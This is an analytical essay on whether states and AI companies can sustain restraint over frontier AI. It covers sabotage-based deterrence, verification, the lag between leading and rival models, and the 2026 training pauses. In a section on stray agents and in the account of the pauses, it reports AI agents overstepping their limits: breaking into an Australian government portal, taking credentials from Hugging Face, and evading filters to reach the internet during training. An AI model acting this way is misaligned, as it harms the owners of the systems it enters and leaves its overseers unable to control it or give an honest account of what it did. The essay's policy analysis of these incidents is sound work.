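Iran's later behaviour is the best evidence that Western action against its nuclear programme provoked retaliation. Between 2011 and 2013 Iranian hackers repeatedly disrupted the websites of American banks, and in August 2012 an attack widely attributed to Iran disabled about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. An NSA document from April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked, described the attacks on the banks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. The NSA had reason to know, and it had no obvious reason to blame Western actions in an internal document.

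Stuxnet's effect on other countries is harder to establish. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia was already fighting in Ukraine and had its own reasons to attack. Stuxnet may have made such an operation easier to imagine or excuse, but no public evidence shows that Russia would otherwise have held back.

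Some restraint on attacking infrastructure survived. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese endorsed a voluntary norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure. The attack in Ukraine came within months, so the major powers' conduct toward each other is better evidence of restraint than the text of the norm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although nobody has defined exactly what is off limits. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained access to infrastructure networks in order to disrupt them in a crisis. If so, China has prepared to break this restraint but has so far chosen not to.

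Stuxnet probably did not destroy an established restraint, because few states had the means for such attacks before 2010 and there is little evidence that they were holding back for fear of one another. It did provoke Iran to retaliate, and made it harder for Washington to object when others launched similar attacks. More dangerous attacks, those that would openly harm a major power's population, remained rare.

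### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

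The argument starts from the premise that superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give a state overwhelming power if no other state had it. That state might even be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals who understand this will try to stop it, and they have the means to do so because frontier AI depends on large, exposed data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with poor security. Each state therefore expects sabotage if it pushes AI development too far, and holds back.

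Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and build their own successors. Even a small lead might then quickly become decisive.

A state's possible responses form an escalation ladder. It would begin with spying and covert interference, move up to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and in the extreme case end in wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could stabilise this contest in several ways:

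- Rivals should tell each other which projects they would regard as intolerable and how they would respond.
- They should maintain the ability to disrupt a dangerous project, and avoid hardening their own projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
- They should develop ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, eventually with inspections.

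Barnett and Scher reduce the conditions for stability to three quantities: how well rivals can see each other's progress, how able they are to sabotage it, and the *breakout time* a state needs to advance secretly past the permitted level. A threat of sabotage works only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Suppose a recursion would take six months to produce a decisive lead. A rival that needed three months to recognise it and two to act would have a month to spare. If the recursion took three weeks, the same rival would be far too late.

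Barnett and Scher note that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for a rival state to watch and disrupt the projects. They also ask whether sabotage can work repeatedly, since each attack uses up a method and prompts the victim to improve its defences. The threat of sabotage may therefore weaken over the years.

### Can the threat of sabotage deter?

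Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies a response. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, similarly finds the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new model design that needed few chips. A state that fears missing such an advance will be tempted to act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and may strike first, so poor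 information can lead to a war that neither side wanted.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, since states would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway. In their view, the proposal would give this behavior some structure. They argue that a recursion would be a usable red line, and that red lines need not be precise because deterrence often relies on deliberate ambiguity. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, though one of their critics, David Abecassis, fears it could take days or weeks.

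They are right that many of the risks would exist anyway. But a recursion is a hard line to observe, as METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's own threshold suggests, and a rival government would have to decide whether to attack while knowing much less than METR did.

Another objection concerns the penalty. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that a state gains little by giving in, because halting its own project would cost it about as much as having a rival wreck it. Let V be the value of winning the race, s the chance that rivals stop the project, and C what the state loses through sabotage beyond what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. The state is deterred only if

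s > V / (V + C).

If V is 100 and C is 5, rivals must have at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping the project. As C approaches zero, the required chance approaches 100 per cent. Iklé saw the same problem with merely restoring the situation that existed before a violation. If rivals also imposed a penalty worth 100, the required chance would fall to 49 per cent, but the state would have to know what it was being punished for.

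Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't deter a determined rival, because it delays the project and forces the rival to spend resources on protection. Stuxnet supports the claim about delay. But they also maintain that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", and that early attacks can signal that a state has crossed a line. It is hard for the same operation to go unattributed and send that signal, because a state that mistakes an attack for a software error won't know that anyone is objecting.

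A government might still hold back if it expected some rival to sabotage its project, even without knowing which one. But an attack that the victim never detects does not strengthen that expectation. It may weaken it, because the victim sees no response to its project and concludes that its rivals are not watching. To deter, a saboteur has to let the victim discover at least that someone attacked it, which creates the risk of retaliation that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

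That risk could also make the threat less credible. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then prefer the chance of American dominance to the chance of nuclear war, and Washington might guess this. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that carefully designed deterrence could help to discourage a race, but only if the main decision-makers already believed in it. Most people still see training AI models, unlike bombing a data centre, as a normal commercial activity.

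Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Years of covert attacks slowed that programme but did not persuade Iran to end it, and open war eventually followed. The United States and China would risk nuclear retaliation if they treated each other that way, which may make them more cautious, but the Iranian case gives little reason to expect covert sabotage to become a stable routine.

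### When a training run fails

A state may also suffer a failure that no rival caused. Training a large model involves thousands of chips working together for weeks, and some of them break. When Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It traced most of them to hardware and resumed training each time. But a model may also turn out worse than its developers expected, and they may never find out why.

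Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the unpredictability of training makes covert attacks easier to hide. For the same reason, an innocent fault can look like an attack, though they do not develop this danger.

Suppose one in five major training runs fails without sabotage, and four in five fail when a rival is sabotaging the programme. Each failure then multiplies the odds of sabotage by four. The table shows how quickly suspicion could grow.

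| Suspicion before any failure | After one failed run | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |

One programme in 25 would fail twice in a row without any sabotage. A government that began with little suspicion would probably look for a technical cause, while one that began by putting the probability of sabotage at 20 per cent would now put it at 80 per cent. This is a problem for MAIM, which deters only if each state believes that its rivals are ready to sabotage it. A state that believes this is more likely to blame a rival for an ordinary fault.

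The repeated game shows when restraint on sabotage could survive such errors. Here defection means secretly sabotaging the rival, and the victim sees only whether its run has failed. Let a be the chance of an innocent failure, b the chance of failure under sabotage, and r the share of failures that the victim punishes. The false-alarm rate is then f = ra, and the chance of catching and answering real sabotage is q = rb. Putting these into the earlier condition gives

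r[b − a(T − P)/(R − P)] ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

With a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and the usual values (R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9), restraint is possible at T = 5 if the victim punishes at least 28 per cent of failures. A state that had never sabotaged anyone would then be punished about once every 18 rounds. At T = 12 the expression in square brackets is negative, so no amount of punishment is enough. The reward for sabotage might well be that high if the alternative were letting a rival gain a decisive lead.

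A careful saboteur would make detection harder by doing less damage. As the failure rate under sabotage falls towards the normal rate, failures become weaker evidence of an attack, though the attacks also achieve less.

Better investigation would help more than harsher punishment. If investigators could identify the cause of nine innocent failures in ten without mistaking any sabotage for an accident, a would fall to 0.02. Restraint would then be possible even at T = 12, provided the victim punished nearly three-quarters of the remaining failures. Unlike most ways of verifying an AI agreement, such investigation requires no access to the rival's secrets, because the evidence is in the victim's own data centres. But it is optimistic to assume that investigators would never miss sabotage. Iran had the damaged centrifuges and still took a long time to learn what had happened to them.

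A government that did find proof would face a new form of the disclosure dilemma. To convince other countries that a rival had ruined a training run, it might have to reveal how it trains its models and where they are vulnerable. It might prefer to retaliate in secret. If the rival was innocent, it would then have an unexplained failure of its own.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

A suspicious event may now also be the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body.

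OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. They emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to a public address for security tips, where the agency noticed it about a day and a half later. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had viewed patient records or deleted data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and confirmed that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

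In July, a larger intrusion hit Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. The company found that a system of autonomous agents had entered its internal networks and taken credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but does not identify the operator, and the company did not yet know which AI model had powered the agents. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

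In both incidents, an agent entered systems that its operator had not told it to attack, and for some time the operator could not have given a truthful account even if asked. If the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected an American operation, and an honest denial from Washington would have sounded the same as a false one. This danger to restraint is an inference from the two cases, since neither shows that a government has mistaken a stray agent for a foreign intelligence service or used one as an excuse.

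Stray agents would also give a saboteur a cover story. A state caught interfering with a rival's project could blame a company's experiment gone wrong, and there are now real, public examples of such experiments. Suppose an AI developer suffers two unexplained intrusions a year, one by a rival state and one by criminals. If stray agents add two more, the chance that any given intrusion came from the rival falls from one-half to one-quarter. A government that responds only when the odds are at least even will stop responding, and one that responds to every intrusion will be wrong three times out of four.

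Wildeford and Delaney had anticipated part of this problem, asking whom a victim should punish when "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator" attacks it. They thought attribution might become impossible. It was possible in these two cases, but it relied heavily on OpenAI's own records and admissions. Another company might keep poorer records, or its government might forbid it to say anything.

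OpenAI has offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. Quick disclosure could prevent a misunderstanding between friendly countries. It might not be enough between rivals, because a laboratory that had lost months of work would have little reason to believe a foreign company's claim that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

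## The argument that AI restraint is inherently less stable

The case for thinking that restraint over AI is inherently less stable than restraint over nuclear testing has four premises:

1. Restraint lasts only if a rival is likely to detect a defection, attribute it and answer it in time.
2. The AI acts that matter are harder to observe than nuclear tests.
3. A successful defection in AI could bring a larger and more lasting gain.
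4. Monitoring good enough to compensate would expose too much for rivals to accept it.

In the repeated game, a rival is less likely to detect and respond to a violation that is hard to see. When violations bring a larger gain, the rival also has to detect and respond to a larger share of them to deter cheating. On this argument, AI would have both problems, and the premise about monitoring rules out the obvious remedy of watching more closely. Calling AI restraint "inherently" less stable means that the difficulty comes from the nature of AI and would remain however much monitoring improved.

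### Does restraint need detection?

Several restraints were broken openly, including the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 and the long lull in anti-satellite tests in 2007. Others have survived violations that the injured party knew of or strongly suspected, as the present test moratoria have so far. Good detection is therefore neither sufficient for restraint nor always necessary.

The premise is that detection is necessary for restraint but not sufficient, so it is compatible with cases in which restraint collapsed even though the breach was visible. Those cases lacked a timely response. The United States needed months to match the Soviet tests of 1961, and no country faced serious consequences for destroying a satellite. The surviving moratoria also fit the premise fairly well, since they hold firmly only for large explosions, which monitors detect easily.

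Restraint can hold without detection when an act would harm whoever commits it. A state that depends on satellites has reason not to fill their orbits with debris even if nobody is watching. An AI developer that fears losing control of its own system has a similar reason to wait. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. The premise that restraint depends on detection therefore applies only when a party would gain by defecting undetected, after allowing for the harm it would do to itself.

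### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison pairs a giant training run with a large nuclear explosion, and a small run with a nuclear test too small for monitors to detect.

Preparations for giant training runs are easier to observe than the premise implies. Satellites can spot builders clearing land for a large site long before training starts, whereas Washington had no such warning of the Soviet nuclear tests in 1961. But a rival can detect a nuclear explosion when it happens, whereas it can know where a forbidden training run could take place and still not know whether one is under way.

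Outsiders can easily miss both a small AI training run and a small nuclear test. A small nuclear test is a poor substitute for a large one, but a training run near the limit of detection can produce one of the best models in the world, as some of Anthropic's runs did in 2026.

One objection to the premise is that it requires an AI restraint to cover more than a test ban does. Nuclear powers that have stopped testing still design weapons and carry out subcritical experiments. If rivals limited only the largest training runs, the two restraints would look more alike.

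Most proposals for AI aim at more than that. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Such a limit has to cover every route to that level, including small runs and better methods. The premise is therefore sound for limits on capability but weaker for limits on size. However, a limit on size achieves less as developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

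### The model of a decisive lead

The best-developed case for a larger prize is Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which introduces the idea of a "suicide region". Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

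- V is the value of the technology if it works safely.
- π is the chance that it does.
- D is the damage that each rival suffers if it does not.
- I is the cost of deployment.
- S is the follower's share of the value.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. A catastrophe hurts both equally, so the term with D cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

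V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

However, the leader expects to gain from deployment only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

The suicide region lies between these two values. A rival in this region deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss from coming second.

Suppose π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 100 and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds 37.5. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the second threshold would rise to 262.5 while the first stayed at 12.5, so the greater danger would widen the range between them without slowing the race.

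Distrust makes this worse, because a rival that thinks itself more careful than its opponent has an extra reason to lead, worth D times the difference between the two chances of safety. In the example, a government that put its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent would want to lead whatever the technology was worth. Amodei (2026) makes a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

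The weak point is the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy. Let p be the probability of that. With S = 0, waiting then costs p(1 − π)D on average, and it beats deploying if

p < 1 − (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D).

At V = 25, inside the suicide region, a rival should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will deploy is below 50 per cent. If D is 1,000, that threshold rises to 95 per cent. A worse catastrophe therefore deters deployment unless each side is almost certain that the other will deploy.

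Tan acknowledges a 2025 RAND paper in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas acceleration is the default once a race is under way. That may be true of the present race, but the default depends on what rivals expect of each other, and monitoring and visible restraint could change those expectations.

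Monitoring would not always help, though. In Tan's account, reliable proof that a rival is years from success lets the leader slow down and concentrate on safety. Near the end of the race, the laggard may learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything, and rush out an unsafe system. The suggested remedy is to share the prize. With the original numbers, guaranteeing the laggard a 40 per cent share would eliminate the suicide region.

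### How long AI leads last

The follower's share may not be close to zero to begin with if rivals catch up within months, and public evidence suggests that they do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of models whose parameters anyone can download and looked up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put the lag of Chinese models at about four months. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

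A lead of a few months may also be hard to turn into power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. The nuclear precedent supports this doubt. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

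A short public lag does not settle the matter, partly because it measures only when models were released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag also depends on the date it is measured. It was 64 days when Kimi's developer published the model on 4 November, and had grown by 29 days a month later because no better downloadable model had appeared. There is also no single correct measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of different periods, since every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

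Secrecy could also make a lead last longer. American agencies accuse Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, of training its models on the outputs of American ones. If such copying partly explains why rivals catch up so quickly, a state could prevent it by keeping its best model to itself. A hidden lead could then last longer than the lag between public models suggests.

The value of a fixed lead also depends on how fast the technology is improving. If capability on some scale doubled every six months, a three-month lead would put the leader at about 1.4 times its rival's capability. If AI took over most AI research and capability doubled every month, the same lead would put it at eight times.

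Short leads are good evidence that a defection in 2026 would not have been decisive. They are weaker evidence about a defection that sets off a rapid acceleration, which is the kind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to deter. The premise that defection brings a decisive gain therefore holds only if such an acceleration is possible and a rival could not join in before it ended. Nobody knows whether both conditions will be met, but governments that believe a lead would be decisive will act much as they would if it were.

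### Letting outsiders in without giving secrets away

The premise that adequate monitoring would expose too much has become less convincing since AI companies began admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic has given METR staff unusually deep access. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The assessors work on site in a secure environment, within an agreed scope, and may publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators, and Lifland (2026) supports the idea in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, an otherwise critical response.

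Under these arrangements, a company can open its records to a few people without opening them to its competitors. Persuading a hostile government is harder, because it sees only the evaluators' conclusions and must decide whether to trust them. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that an American laboratory has broken a limit, and that evaluators would catch four violations in five and never accuse an innocent company. A clean report would lower its estimate of the chance of a violation from 50 to 17 per cent. If Beijing also thought there was an even chance that Washington controlled what the evaluators published, the same report would lower that estimate only to 38 per cent. Evaluators inside a known laboratory would also learn little about a secret government project elsewhere.

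Companies can also publish a few results without the methods behind them. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to use figures like those it released on text prediction, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches a shared safety threshold. Such figures reveal little about how to build a model, but rivals cannot independently check them, and the figures do not cover models that a company chooses not to report.

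The strongest precedent for narrow access is the sensor that American inspectors used on missiles leaving a Soviet plant. It worked because the banned missile had a physical feature that an instrument could measure. Nobody has yet found an equally simple sign of a forbidden training run. The premise is therefore right about broad access to a rival's records but unproven for narrow access, which no two hostile governments have tried for AI.

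### The pauses of 2026

Two American companies held back from training in the autumn of 2026, and their conduct is some evidence of what AI restraint looks like in practice.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet during training and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company planned to start a new training run with more safeguards rather than restart the affected one. ChatGPT and the company's paid services for developers kept running as usual, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

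OpenAI disclosed the pause on 25 September, so rivals relying on public sources could not have known of it, or matched it, for the first five of its eleven days. After the announcement, outsiders could confirm only that the public services were still running. Satellite images could not have shown that training had stopped, because the same chips can also serve customers. OpenAI had not yet announced its embedded assessors, so the public had to rely on the company's word that it had paused.

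Anthropic's restraint was longer but narrower. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It kept selling its existing models and continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

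Outsiders could not easily check this either. The evaluators inside Anthropic could probably find out whether the run had started, but a foreign government would have to rely on them or on its own spies.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about one-twentieth of the delay, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two claims are compatible, since a company can lose weeks on its next product while its research continues at almost the same speed.

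Anthropic has adopted another restraint, as an experiment: it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that such a rule, if it lasted, would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Their estimate comes from the same forecasting model as Lifland's, so the two are not independent. If the estimates are roughly right, the visible restraint on a large training run would delay superintelligence less than a rule about what employees do with a finished model, which is something outsiders can't observe.

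Neither pause was tacit restraint in the full sense, because neither company made its restraint depend on a rival's. When OpenAI held back some training for two weeks in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. A report that Fudan University describes similarly concluded that a laboratory that stops alone mostly falls behind, so a useful pause has to be simultaneous, international and verified.

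The pauses are still evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Tan's model, in which even a limited disaster would not slow the race. OpenAI slowed down after an incident far short of a disaster, and says that doing so hurt it competitively. But eleven days is a small sacrifice, and both companies evidently expected to stay in the race. Their behaviour shows little about what they, or their governments, would do if a rival were close to a decisive lead.

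### Which acts a restraint could cover

The five AI acts in the table differ from one another as much as they differ from nuclear tests. The ratings are rough judgements that assume a foreign government with good satellites and spies but no inspectors.

| Act | Detection | Attribution | Gain | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear test | Almost certain | Usually easy | Modest for experienced powers, larger for others | Rivals can test in reply, but the knowledge remains |
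| Nuclear test below the threshold | Doubtful | Easy at a known site | Small to moderate | The knowledge remains |
| Very large training run | Good for the site, poor for the run | Owner usually clear, user less so | Large | Possible before the run ends, very hard afterwards |
| Smaller training run | Poor | Weak if the developer rents its chips | Moderate and growing | Very hard once a model exists |
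| Research on methods | Very poor | Hard until results appear | Possibly the largest | Almost none |
| Copying of models | Fair for bulk use of a public service, poor for theft | Fair, though intermediaries can hide the customer | Quick catching-up, but no lead by itself | Almost none |
| Sabotage | Good for the damage, poor for the cause | Poor | Delay for the rival | Often good, though the victim loses time |

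If rivals settled on a limit without negotiating, they would most likely limit very large training runs, because these come closest to having a conspicuous boundary. Developers would then have a strong incentive to shift effort into smaller runs and better methods, much as states turned from destructive anti-satellite tests to missile-defence trials. Anthropic's delay is a small example, since the company postponed the conspicuous run but continued its smaller-scale research.

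Copying a rival's models itself violates restraint and is almost impossible to undo, but it also shortens leads, which reduces the reward for racing ahead. A government that stopped all copying of its models might therefore make its rival more anxious about falling behind for good.

Sabotage fits the argument least well. It usually just delays a rival, so the premise about a lasting advantage applies only if the delay decides the race. Restraint on sabotage is instead fragile because accidental failures look like attacks.

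### "Inherently", or with today's monitoring?

Some of these obstacles are inherent to AI. Models and methods are information, so anyone who has them can copy them easily, and no one can prove that every copy is gone. The same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. A new training technique may exist only in a few people's heads. Better satellites will not change these facts, which is why the case for inherent instability is strongest when applied to research on methods.

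Other obstacles reflect the tools and institutions of 2026. Most chips do not yet keep trustworthy logs of their work, rivals have no agreed definition of a forbidden run, and evaluators depend on the companies they examine. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, treats these problems as solvable. It says the world "today" lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the frontier deliberately, and asks the American government to support an international effort to build them. It also mentions the competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, which better tools would only partly reduce.

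The size of the prize depends partly on how the technology turns out and partly on policy. A promise to share the benefits would make second place less frightening, but only if rivals believed it, and a state with a decisive lead might have little reason to keep it.

The comparison with nuclear testing is also somewhat unfair, because it sets a new problem against a mature monitoring system. Underground tests were hard to verify in the late 1950s, and they can be detected now because of decades of work on seismology. A similar effort might help to verify limits on very large training runs, especially while a few firms make nearly all the advanced chips. But AI monitors, unlike seismologists, would have to keep up as the training runs they needed to detect rapidly became smaller.
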